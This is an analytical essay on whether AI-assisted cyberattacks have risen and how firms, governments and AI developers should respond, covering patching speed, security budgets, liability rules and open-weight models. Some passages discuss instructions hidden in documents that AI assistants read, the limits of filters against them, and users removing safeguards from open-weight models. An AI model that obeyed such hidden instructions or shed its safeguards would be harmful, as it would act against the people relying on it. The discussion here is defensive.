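A large increase in successful attacks caused by AI should eventually show up in national totals, but by the autumn of 2026 it mostly hadn't. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found.

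Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Such a rise can occur without much change in the total number of attacks. Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents a month, of which 20 involve AI. If the number involving AI rises fivefold to 100, the total grows by only 8%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary monthly variation. If the attackers were already active and have only changed their tools, the total may not grow at all.

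The published campaigns also account for few break-ins compared with the total. The FortiGate case, the hacked websites, Gambit's two cases and Unit 42's add up to about 735, even if every firewall counts as a separate victim. That is equal to about 3% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's collection for a single year. The true share of breaches involving AI could be much larger, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used it.

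Timing also makes it hard to compare 2024 with 2026. Anthropic reported the first largely AI-run campaign in November 2025, and the NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September 2026. Annual totals for 2024 and 2025 therefore cover a period when AI mostly gave advice or wrote code for human attackers, and complete figures for 2026 can't be published before the year ends.

Each of the usual totals can also move for reasons unrelated to AI:

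- Ransomware counts often rely on the websites where gangs name victims who haven't paid. The lists grow when more victims refuse to pay, and shrink when police close down a large gang. A single flaw in a popular product can add hundreds of names in a month.
- Insurance claims rise when more firms buy cover and fall when insurers accept only well-protected customers. Many of the neglected small firms that cheap attacks might reach have no cyber insurance, so their losses never appear.
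- Reported losses depend heavily on a few disasters. One attack on the scale of WannaCry could hide any trend among ordinary victims.

Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that cyber insurance prices were down even though risks were up. This suggests that claims had not already surged, since insurers lose money if they fail to anticipate a surge. But competition between insurers can also push prices down, and most policies run for a year at a fixed price, so the lower prices are better evidence about the recent past than about 2027.

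The totals so far are evidence against the claim that AI has caused a general wave of break-ins. They can't rule out an increase of a few per cent, or a larger one among small firms that report nothing. They also don't show what would have happened without AI. If defenders used AI to fix thousands of flaws while attackers used it to break in more often, the total could stay flat even though both effects were large.

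Changes in the kinds of victims may show AI's effect sooner than changes in their number. If cheaper attacks are reaching organisations that attackers used to ignore, a growing share of victims should be small firms with weak protections and no previous intrusion. If AI is defeating defences that used to deter attackers, a growing share should have had current patches, two-factor login and closed ports. If neither share changes, AI has probably only helped the same attackers break into the same kinds of organisations faster. Incident response firms and insurers already ask clients about most of these protections, so they could publish the answers alongside their attack counts.

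## Whether patching can keep pace with AI-built exploits

The attacker who used AI to enter 600 firewalls failed against patched services. But AI that can turn a newly published flaw into an exploit within hours may leave defenders too little time to patch. Exploited flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way attackers get in, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's breach reports, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

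Three dates matter for each flaw: disclosure, when its details become public, usually together with a fix; first exploitation, when somebody first uses the flaw in an attack; and installation, when a given organisation applies the fix. An organisation that installs the fix after first exploitation is exposed for the days in between.

Suppose a firm installs every fix 30 days after disclosure. If attackers first use a flaw on day 40, the firm is never exposed. If AI helps them use it on day 5, the firm is exposed for 25 days. If they start ten days before disclosure, it is exposed for 40 days, and patching on the day of disclosure would remove only 30 of them.

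### Attackers who avoid work

Attackers have often been slow to use new flaws. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute this to the skilled work needed to build a reliable exploit. Once an exploit exists, using it on another thousand machines takes little extra effort, so an attacker whose current exploit still earns money has little reason to build another. The model describes attackers who want large numbers of victims, not spies after a particular one.

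In the model, a flaw affects a share θ of N machines, and their owners patch it at a rate λ. After time t, the number of machines still open to attack is

N · θ · e^(−λt)

A second exploit adds income only from machines that the first one never opened. Let M be the number of those machines, r the income from each per day, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The model's profit function then implies that the second exploit is worth building only if its cost C satisfies

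C < rM / (λ + δ)

Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, because a second flaw in the same version wouldn't give them access to any more machines. They also expect these attackers to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and to adopt new ones slowly.

They tested the predictions on about two million records from Symantec's security software, collected in 2013 from more than a million computers. Each record pairs an earlier attack with a later one. In every type of software, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

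The main exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers made heavy use of two flaws in the same version. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to build. This is only one pair of flaws, but it suggests that attackers stop ignoring second flaws when exploits become easy to build.

The evidence has limits. Results for server software were mixed, and the team's fullest model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern. AI would probably have much the same effect in that case, because it could relieve a shortage of skill as well as reduce the work involved.

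A criminal market provides separate evidence that cost matters. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, describes joining a Russian forum where sellers offered standalone exploits at a median price of $3,000. Half of these exploits appeared more than 75 days after the flaw became public. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a mass scale halved.

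### What cheaper exploits should change

If AI makes exploits less work to build, work-averse attackers should use more flaws, and sooner. The paper's formula for the timing depends on an extra rule about when the attacker stops waiting. Without that rule, the attacker in the model builds the second exploit either immediately or never.

A simpler version, which is new here, assumes that a new flaw lets the attacker back into machines whose owners have patched an old one. Let V be what the new exploit would earn if the attacker had no other. As patching makes the old exploit less useful, the new one starts to pay after

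t = −ln(1 − C/V) / λ

If C is at least as large as V, it never pays.

In the table, the attacker already has a free exploit for an old flaw in each of two programs. A new exploit would be worth $100,000 for the popular program and $20,000 for the niche one. Owners patch 90% of machines within six months, which is slightly faster than in a study that Allodi and colleagues cite.

| Cost of building an exploit | Popular program | Niche program |
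|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 127 days | Never |
| $40,000 | 40 days | Never |
| $8,000 | 7 days | 40 days |
| $800 | Under 1 day | 3 days |

A ranking of flaws based on past attacks may stop working if AI makes exploits cheaper, because it lists the flaws that were worth exploiting at the old price. In an invented example, a company can safely patch a niche flaw last when exploits cost $40,000 or more, but has only three days to patch it when they cost $800.

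Some other advice depends on exploits being hard to build too. Because mass attackers tended to use one flaw per version, Allodi and colleagues suggested that a filter blocking that one attack could sometimes replace an update. This is useful for industrial equipment that nobody can update. But if attackers can easily build an exploit for another flaw in the same version, the filter may protect the equipment for only a short time.

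The price rule from the Russian market gives a rough estimate of the effect. If it also held for falling prices, an eightfold fall would raise a flaw's chance of mass exploitation from 1% to about 7.5%. But the rule is only a correlation. Older exploits are cheaper, but they are also better known, and that may be why more attackers use them.

### What AI-built exploits cost

In tests, AI systems can already reproduce about half of published flaws for a few dollars each. The first three rows of the table come from earlier work that *FORGE* (2026) reviews, and the last row comes from *NICE* (2026).

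| System or test | Flaws tried | Success rate | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agents | 15 | 87% | – |
| CVE-GENIE | 841 | 51% | $2.77 |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical website flaws | 13% at best | – |
| NICE | 110 | 55% | $0.73 |

The success rates differ because the tests use different flaws and different standards of proof. In the NICE test, an agent running on an inexpensive model was given only each flaw's catalogue number, with a limit of 90 minutes and $2. It could consult published exploits, which made some of the work easier. Each accepted result cost about $1.34, including the cost of failed attempts.

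These rates are probably not the upper limit. Nearly half of CVE-GENIE's failures came from running out of time or money, so a larger budget would help, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than most of those tested.

But $1.34 isn't comparable with the $3,000 that criminals used to pay. A test exploit has to work once on a machine that researchers set up to be vulnerable, while a criminal wants one that works on many different machines without setting off alarms. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) also notes that the leading models often need a lot of computing to write exploits and frequently refuse to write them.

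Some AI-generated exploits don't work. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, and the number of flaws with an exploit in the same year rose 16.5% from the year before. It attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, including exploits that were misleading or didn't function.

### Whether attackers have become faster

Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. In 2018, they began an average of 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security.

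A few very early exploits can make the average negative even if attackers exploit most of the flaws after the patch. If they exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is also minus seven days. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

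More recent figures are less dramatic. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first found evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026. Attacks on 23.4% of them began on or before the day the flaw entered the public CVE catalogue. The share was 29% in 2025 and 23.6% in 2024, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026).

This is the nearest available figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, but it is approximate because a fix can come out before or after the catalogue entry. It also counts each flaw once, however many victims it has. The share can be much higher for particular kinds of attack. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 first became known through zero-day attacks.

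Garrity also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. VulnCheck's full breakdown shows that the change happened mostly more than a month after publication, so it may not be the effect of AI. The table, calculated from that breakdown, gives the share of exploited flaws that an organisation would have patched before the first known attack, assuming a fix was available on the publication date.

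| Time taken to install fixes | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 71% | 77% |
| 31 days | 62% | 61% |
| 1 year | 36% | 30% |

An organisation that patches within a month beat the first known attack about as often in 2026 as in 2025, while one that takes a year did so less often. Patching within a month was already too late for almost four in ten of these flaws. Patching late doesn't always lead to a break-in, because the first known attack may be on somebody else.

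Attackers also exploited somewhat more flaws, as the work-averse model predicts. The 495 newly exploited flaws were 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%, so attackers exploited a smaller share of them. Rapid7 (2026) reports a sharper rise for 2025, when the number of new, severe flaws with confirmed attacks grew from 71 to 146. Garrity's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was close to 200 in the first half of 2026, about the same as in the two previous years.

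So far, these figures give little support to the claim that AI has overwhelmed defenders who patch quickly. But they mostly describe attackers who didn't have the best models. Evidence of exploitation also often appears months late, so a rush of AI-built exploits in the autumn of 2026 would not show up in the figures.

### How long organisations take to install fixes

Defenders are falling behind partly because they have more to patch. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) draws on more than a billion patching records from Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw as exploited, up from 27% in 2024. Around 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

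The median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days, and organisations fixed more flaws than ever before. But the number of cases grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million.

Verizon's own figure for the median time to patch a flaw fully is much longer, and it rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reports. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected system separately, whereas an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has fixed every affected system. If a firm patches 99 servers in a week and finds and patches the hundredth after six weeks, its typical server took a week, but patching the flaw fully took six. The longer figure is the relevant one when security depends on the weakest link.

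Verizon's team suggests that these data may show a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for patching that relies on people to set priorities, approve changes and schedule restarts. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some force because an organisation that needs two weeks to approve a change can't patch in three days, however good its staff are.

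In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered American federal agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws first, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. The shortest deadline is now three days. Agencies had about two weeks under the earlier rules, according to the patching company Automox. The order also lets them defer less dangerous flaws, so they have fewer to repair quickly.

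Reserving the three-day deadline for flaws that attackers use is sensible as long as those flaws are a small share of the total. The share was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, by Garrity's count. If exploits become easier to build and that share rises, more flaws will need the three-day deadline. Most British businesses don't even have a 14-day policy, so they would be far from meeting it.

### Whether AI can speed up the fixes

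AI helps defenders most where the slow step is writing or testing a fix. The evidence suggests that AI is worse at writing fixes than at writing exploits. *FORGE* cites a test on 22 previously unknown flaws in which even the best models found and patched only a fraction. Mierczuk and colleagues tested fixes with similarly disappointing results.

A fix is harder to write than an exploit because it has to stop every way of using the flaw while keeping the program working, whereas an exploit only has to work in one way. Attackers also gain more from making many attempts, because they need only one success and a failed exploit can do them little harm, while a failed fix can take a hospital's booking system offline.

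Testing is more promising. Each recipe an agent writes for *NICE* sets up the vulnerable software, carries out the attack and checks whether it worked. Once a person or program has validated the recipe, anyone can run it again without AI. A software maker could run it after every update to check that an old flaw hasn't come back, although a fix that blocks the recorded attack may not block others.

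Even if AI wrote perfect fixes, it would shorten only part of the delay. If a vendor takes 14 days to write a fix and a customer takes 43 to install it, the total is 57 days. An AI that wrote the fix in a day would cut the total to 44 days. Halving the installation time instead would cut it to about 36.

### Repair that never ends

Defenders who repair flaws faster may still never finish. Majumdar and Chavan examine this problem for the defences of AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In one of their examples, an attacker can hide instructions in the documents that an AI assistant reads.

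The defender tests the system in rounds and repairs whatever weaknesses the tests reveal. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and in each round the tests have at least probability ε of revealing each attack that still works. If repairs work and stay in place, the defender is certain to block all N attacks eventually, in at most N/ε rounds on average.

With 1,000 attacks and a discovery chance of 1%, that limit is 100,000 rounds, but the true number is far smaller. A tighter result from the same paper implies at least a 99% chance of finishing within 1,152 rounds.

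Repairs that remove a cause shared by many attacks save much more time than repairs that block one attack each. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair blocks only the attack just tested, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into 50 equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average drops to about 225 rounds.

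These results apply to a fixed set of attacks. If the assistant keeps gaining new tools or can read longer documents, new attacks become possible. The defender can then block each attack eventually but always have others left to block. A company that patches each flaw within a month is in a similar position if its suppliers keep disclosing new ones. Its security depends on how many flaws are open at once and for how long.

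Faster repair can also reduce the harm from break-ins without making them rarer. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's cases with cheap attacks, a defender who can pay for faster repair suffers a break-in 58% of the time, the same as one who can't, but spends less than half as long compromised. The break-in rate stays the same because this defender moves some money from finding flaws to repair, and the two changes offset each other.

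The saving matters if harm builds up over time, as when a spy reads email for months, but much less if an intruder copies a customer database in the first hour. In the model, harm is proportional to time, so it probably overstates the value of quick repair against thieves who need access only once.

### Removing the system from the race

An organisation can avoid the race to patch by closing a port or retiring an old system, because an exploit is useless against something the attacker can't reach. This also works against zero-days.

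By a rough estimate from VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, an organisation that patches within a month would be too late for 39 of every 100 exploited flaws, and one that patches on the same day would be too late for 23. If the first organisation kept patching within a month but removed half of its exposed systems, it would be too late for about 19. Halving exposure would therefore help slightly more than same-day patching, which hardly anyone can achieve.

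This assumes that the flaws are spread evenly over the exposed systems and that attackers have no other way to reach the ones taken offline. An organisation would probably start with the systems it needs least, which may not be the ones that attackers exploit most. Studies directly comparing the two approaches seem to be lacking.

Many of the most attacked systems have to be reachable from the internet. A third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in software for running websites, and a shop can't close its website to the public. Attackers also often target devices that connect a company's network to the internet, such as those that let staff log in from home. A company can hide the management page of such a device, but the device itself has to stay reachable. These systems need fast patching, and reducing exposure elsewhere gives the company more time to patch them.

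British advice combines the two approaches. Whitehouse of the NCSC, warning of a wave of patches, told security teams to start with systems that outsiders can reach and then work inwards, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The agency also recommends installing updates by default, except on systems where a faulty update could endanger people, and says patching alone is not enough, according to Security Affairs.

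The argument for removing exposure is strongest for equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. Its owner can't patch faster, and may have relied on attackers not bothering to build an exploit for something so old or unusual. AI makes that assumption less safe. A factory that can't afford to replace its old machines may still be able to disconnect them from the internet, which would cost much less and protect them from most remote attackers. An intruder already inside the network could still attack them, so they would also need a barrier between them and the rest of the network.

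## How to divide a security budget between basic and AI-specific defences

A factory with $20,000 to spend on security could put a barrier around its old machines, pay for faster patching or buy software that spots AI-written scams. The best rule is to spend each dollar where it most reduces expected loss, allowing for how attackers will adapt.

The order of purchases can depend on that last condition. Suppose an attacker tries to break into a firm once a year. A stolen password works 40% of the time, and a phone call that imitates the director's voice works 30% of the time. The attacker uses whichever works better, and a break-in costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year. A second login factor would cut the password attack's success rate to 5%, and a rule that staff call back on a known number would cut the phone attack's to 5%.

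If the firm adopts the call-back rule first, it saves nothing, because the attacker would use a password anyway. If it adopts the second factor first, the attacker switches to the phone, and the expected loss falls to $60,000. Adding the call-back rule then saves another $50,000. A defence against AI impersonation can therefore save nothing until a firm has a basic protection, then become the best one to buy next.

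### How much to spend in total

The best-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm holds information whose loss would cost it L. Without further spending, the chance of a breach is v, and spending z lowers it to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

Spending should stop when the next dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. Mathematicians later extended this limit to any case where the share of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never rises. The best amount can be far below the limit.

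Gordon and Loeb also found that firms shouldn't always spend the most on their most vulnerable information, because it can be extremely expensive to protect. They may do better to concentrate on information at moderate risk.

Their attacker doesn't react to the firm's actions. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who sees the defences and then decides how many times to try, if at all. In one example, a breach costs the firm $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. Every $10,000 of protection multiplies an attempt's chance of success by its original value, so the first $10,000 cuts a 50% chance to 25% but a 90% chance only to 81%. The amounts in the table are new calculations from the two models.

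| Chance that an attempt succeeds, before spending | Best spending if the attacker doesn't react | Best spending if the attacker reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7,300 | $4,600 |
| 50% | $17,900 | $23,900 |
| 75% | $26,700 | $71,800 |
| 90% | $0 | $0 |

In the 50% row, spending $17,900 would cut the chance that one attempt succeeds to 14%. But an attacker who reacts would then try about three times and get in 36% of the time. Spending another $6,000 would make success so unlikely that the attacker wouldn't try. In the 20% row, the firm can spend less than the optimal amount in Gordon and Loeb's model, because the attacker gives up sooner.

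In the 75% row, the best spending is 72% of the potential loss. The 37% limit applies to the expected loss of $75,000 and would allow only about $27,600. Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending can come close to the whole loss, and that the firm should pay enough to deter every attack, spend nothing, or in some cases spend something in between. If AI halved the cost of an attempt, the best spending would rise to $33,600 in the 50% row and to $95,000 in the 75% row, where the firm would be close to giving up on defence.

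These models assume that the firm knows the attacker's costs and gains, which it rarely does. They also treat protection as a single sum, so they help a firm decide how much to spend but not how to divide the money. To divide it, a firm has to know which kind of attack each defence would stop.

### What AI-specific defences add

AI-specific defences fall into five groups, and basic protections can replace some much better than others.

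| Defence | Attack uplift it answers | Does a basic protection already do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to capable models | Higher chance of success, more people able to attack | On easy routes, but often not against zero-days |
| Misuse monitoring by AI companies | Lower cost, more people able to attack | On easy routes |
| AI-based detection | Greater speed | No, once an intruder is inside |
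| Checks against impersonation | More convincing deception at lower cost | Mostly |
| Protection of an organisation's own AI agents | None directly, since the agent is itself a new route | Partly, by limiting what the agent can reach |

An ordinary firm can't buy limits on access to AI models or monitoring for their misuse, because AI companies and governments decide on those. It can only estimate how much it would suffer if those controls failed. A firm that requires a second login factor is fairly safe from someone who guesses common passwords, whichever AI model that person uses. Limits on access matter more when a capable model could find a zero-day.

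Misuse monitoring makes attacks harder by forcing attackers to replace banned accounts or switch to a worse model. But it detects misuse after it has started. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage group that used Claude, but only after the group had got into some of its targets. And no company can monitor a model that an attacker runs on their own computer.

AI-based detection is the main defence against faster attackers, because a human team may not read an alert in time. But attackers adapt. Bono expects them to invest in evasion as detection improves, and they can respond to better alert sorting by flooding defenders with false alerts. Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find the gaps before attackers do. Bono argues that this helps but can't remove the problem, since attackers can change tactics immediately, while defenders have to avoid breaking systems that people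 rely on. Detection also achieves little if nobody has the authority to disconnect a machine overnight.

Most checks against impersonation are older than AI voice cloning. A login that requires a hardware key doesn't depend on recognising a voice, and a rule that two people must approve a large payment works as well against a cloned voice as against a human actor. Calling back on a known number works however good the imitation is. Software that detects fake voices is the AI-specific alternative, but it has to improve whenever the fakes do.

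An organisation's own AI agents need new protections, for example against instructions hidden in documents. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* cites a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of filters can stop every attack of this kind. Filters can be updated, but further training of the model can weaken protections that used to work. The most dependable defence is therefore the familiar one of limiting what the agent can do. An assistant without access to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever instructions a document contains.

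How much a firm should spend on protecting its agents depends on how capable they are and how much a breach would cost. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence (2026)*, the best amount is

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1)

where α is the amount of AI the firm uses, θ its capability and λ the size of the loss from a breach. If λθ is 1 or less, the best amount is zero. At 4, the firm should spend one unit on defence for each unit of AI it uses, and at 9 it should spend two. A chatbot that only recites a shop's opening hours probably needs no special defence, but an agent that can read customer files and send emails may need a lot.

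### A small firm, a bank and a software project

In an invented example, a firm of 20 people relies on passwords alone. Each year it has a 10% chance of a break-in through a stolen password and a 2% chance of one through other routes. A break-in costs $50,000. A second login factor costs $500 a year and blocks nine in ten intruders who have a password, but a third of those it blocks get in another way. An AI detection service costs $2,000 a year and stops half of all intruders before they do any damage.

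| Yearly saving | Today | If AI doubles the chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Second login factor | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Detection service, added afterwards | $1,500 | $3,000 |

The second factor returns six dollars for every dollar spent, so the firm should buy it first in both cases. The detection service isn't worth $2,000 today, but it would be if the chance of a break-in doubled. AI help for attackers can therefore make a new product worth buying without changing what the firm should buy first.

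Many small firms would lose much less than $50,000 in a break-in. If this firm would lose $5,000, the second factor would save it only $300 a year, which is less than the second factor costs. Considering only its own losses, the firm would be right to refuse it, even if a break-in could harm its customers.

A well-run bank or hospital already has the basic protections, so it should spend its next dollar on noticing intruders faster. AISI found that two OpenAI models could take over a hardened network when nobody was watching it, and a bank can watch its network. Suppose a full breach would cost the bank $50 million, and an attacker with a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra gets a foothold once every 20 years. Cutting the average time to notice an intruder from 24 hours to four would lower the chance of a full breach from 53% to 2%, according to Lohn's formula for delay. That would reduce expected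 losses by about $1.3 million a year, or ten times as much if AI makes such attempts ten times as common.

Quick detection is less useful when the damage is immediate and permanent. Two US Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) that nothing can substitute for prevention in such cases. Their proof assumes that a review can't stop the harmful action in time. This gives banks a reason to hold large transfers until a person approves them, rather than rely on an alert afterwards. Backups let a hospital recover records that attackers have locked, but prevention matters more for theft because stolen records can't be made private again.

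Nagaraj and Lee also warn about many institutions building agents on the same AI model. A weakness in that model could affect them all at once, however many separate agents they have. Each bank would spend too little on prevention because it bears only part of the harm that spreads from it. The argument is mathematical and its parameters are invented, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the shortfall. But it does give regulators a reason to care about which model a bank chooses, even if the choice is sensible for the bank.

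A well-protected bank may also get more from a dollar spent on its suppliers' security than on its own. If an intruder can reach the bank's systems through an outside accountant who uses only a password, the bank might reasonably pay for the accountant's two-factor authentication before buying more protection for itself.

When the maintainers of widely used software fix a flaw, most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose 10,000 firms use a program with a flaw that would lead to a $50,000 break-in at 1% of them. The expected loss is $5 million in total but only $500 for each firm. A fix that takes $5,000 of a programmer's time wouldn't be worth it for any one firm, but it saves $3 million if 60% of the firms install it before an attack.

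AI tools for finding flaws would do little to help maintainers who already can't keep up with repairs, and the backlog may still be growing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026, a month that became known as "Black October". Extra money should usually go to people and tools for checking and repairing flaws, and to automatic updates.

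Maintainers need basic protections as well. An intruder who takes over a maintainer's account could send malicious code to all 10,000 firms as an official update. A hardware key that costs perhaps $50 protects every user of the program when a maintainer uses it, compared with one employee's login at the small firm.

### Whether governments should set a minimum

Governments have a reason to intervene because the small firm that refuses a $500 protection has different interests from the bank that depends on that firm. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested some of the options in a simulation of 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers.

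The model uses published data, where available, for the companies' wealth, the ransoms and the cost of recovery. In each round, every attacking group picks 100 companies at random and attacks if it can afford to and expects a profit. Each company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Spending 1% of its wealth on security, about the real average, gives a company a 28% chance of stopping an attack. By the same formula, spending 2% gives it a 52% chance. Some of the spending keeps part of its value in later rounds, so protection can build up.

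| Policy | Result for the companies |
|---|---|
| Free choice | They lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| At least 1% on security | They lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| At least 2% on security | Attacks stop, and they keep a sizeable part of their wealth |
| Compulsory insurance | They lose everything |

Requiring companies to spend 2% therefore works better than letting them choose, even though each company calculates its own best choice perfectly. When spending is voluntary, most companies do nothing at first, and the ransoms they pay make the attackers rich enough to go after stronger targets. With a 1% minimum, attackers survive by targeting small, weak companies. With a 2% minimum, the average company can stop over 70% of attacks by about the tenth round, before the attackers have had time to grow rich, and they can't afford to continue.

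Insurance made little difference in the simulation. When it was compulsory, average protection was slightly worse than under free choice, and the insurers ended up about 10% richer than they began. Insurance sold at no profit didn't help either. A policy repays part of a victim's loss, but it doesn't make the attack less profitable. The simulation leaves out exclusions, though, which real insurers can use to push customers to adopt basic protections.

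The size of the benefit from a 2% minimum depends partly on when the simulation stops. A run ends after 50 rounds without an attack, so companies pay for security over far fewer rounds under the 2% rule than under the 1% rule, where runs last about 700 rounds. The companies earn no income, so paying 2% of their remaining wealth each round would leave them with 36% of their starting wealth after 50 rounds and almost nothing after 700. The stronger result is that attacks stop at 2% but not at 1%.

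Even that result depends on the assumption that companies' wealth never grows. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let it grow by 1% or more a round, companies outgrew their losses even though their protection fell to zero. The researchers decline to draw strong conclusions from this version. The 2% figure also depends on an assumed curve for how well spending works, and on companies modelled on the thousand largest in the world, so it would be a poor basis for a law about 20-person firms.

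Hastings and Sethumadhavan see the results as evidence that security is a weakest-link game, since weak companies lead to the ruin of strong ones even though the researchers built in no such rule. "One weak defender puts everyone at risk", Hastings says in Young (2025), *Virtual Security Testbed Helps Policymakers Prepare for Real-World Threats*. But the published experiments don't test a single weak company among thousands of strong ones. The attackers can't see how well any one company protects itself, so they use an estimate of average protection to decide whether attacks will pay. That makes the outcome closer to total effort than to the weakest-link rule. Hastings's other comparison, with herd immunity, fits better, because a population can have herd immunity even if a few people are unvaccinated.

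The simulation therefore supports a minimum standard, but it doesn't show that one careless firm is enough to ruin everyone. It also leaves out connections between companies, such as a supplier's login to a bank's network, where the weakest-link rule is most likely to hold.

### Making someone pay for a weak link

A government can also leave the choice to firms and make them pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a system pays for the damage when it fails, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than a court requires. Varian shows that strict liability can work when security depends on total effort, but generally not when it depends on the weakest link.

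The earlier example of the bank and the supplier, who value the system at 100 and 10, shows why. If the supplier has to repay the bank's whole loss after any failure, the bank gets 100 whether or not the system fails, so it has no reason to make an effort. This does no harm when security depends on total effort, because the supplier can do all the work, but when security depends on the weakest link, the bank's neglect makes the whole system fail.

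Under a negligence rule, the court would require both the supplier and the bank to make the effort a joint owner would choose, about 4.0 units. A party that falls short pays for the other's loss. The supplier then does best to meet the standard, since it would otherwise risk owing 100, and the bank has no reason to reduce its effort. The chance of failure falls from 10% to 1.8%. Varian notes that other outcomes remain possible, but a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim at. That could help with the coordination failures Weber found in large groups.

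Courts would have to raise the standard if AI made attackers stronger. If attackers become twice as strong, so that each unit of effort protects half as much, the best level of effort in this example rises from 4.0 to 6.6 (this extension of Varian's model is new). A court that kept the old standard would accept a failure rate of 13%, instead of 3.6% under the new one. A standard that lists specific measures, such as a 14-day deadline for patches, is easy to check but can quickly become outdated. A standard that requires "reasonable" care can keep up with such changes, but firms won't know exactly what it requires until somebody sues.

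Liability also works badly against firms that can't pay. A supplier with assets of 10 can't repay a loss of 100, so it has less reason to be careful than the calculation assumes. For such firms, a minimum security standard that an inspector checks in advance may work better than a lawsuit afterwards.

### Restraint among AI developers

Governments can also ask AI companies to keep dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands. These limits follow the weakest-link rule, because attackers will choose the most useful model they can get. If nine developers restrict their models and a tenth releases an equally capable one without restrictions, attackers can use the tenth. Security therefore depends on the least careful developer whose model is good enough.

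In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

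DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test. If attackers could choose only between these two companies' models, Moonshot's decision lowered the best available score from 90.5% to 85.7%. That drop is about half the 9.5 points Moonshot gave up. A larger cut by Moonshot would not have lowered the best available score further unless DeepSeek had made one too.

The cut also left the model very capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

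The best reply is that delay has value even if restraint eventually fails. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months previously. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached a similar figure for a newer open model. While the gap lasts, defenders have a few months to find and fix flaws with each new generation of closed models before anyone can attack with an equally capable open model.

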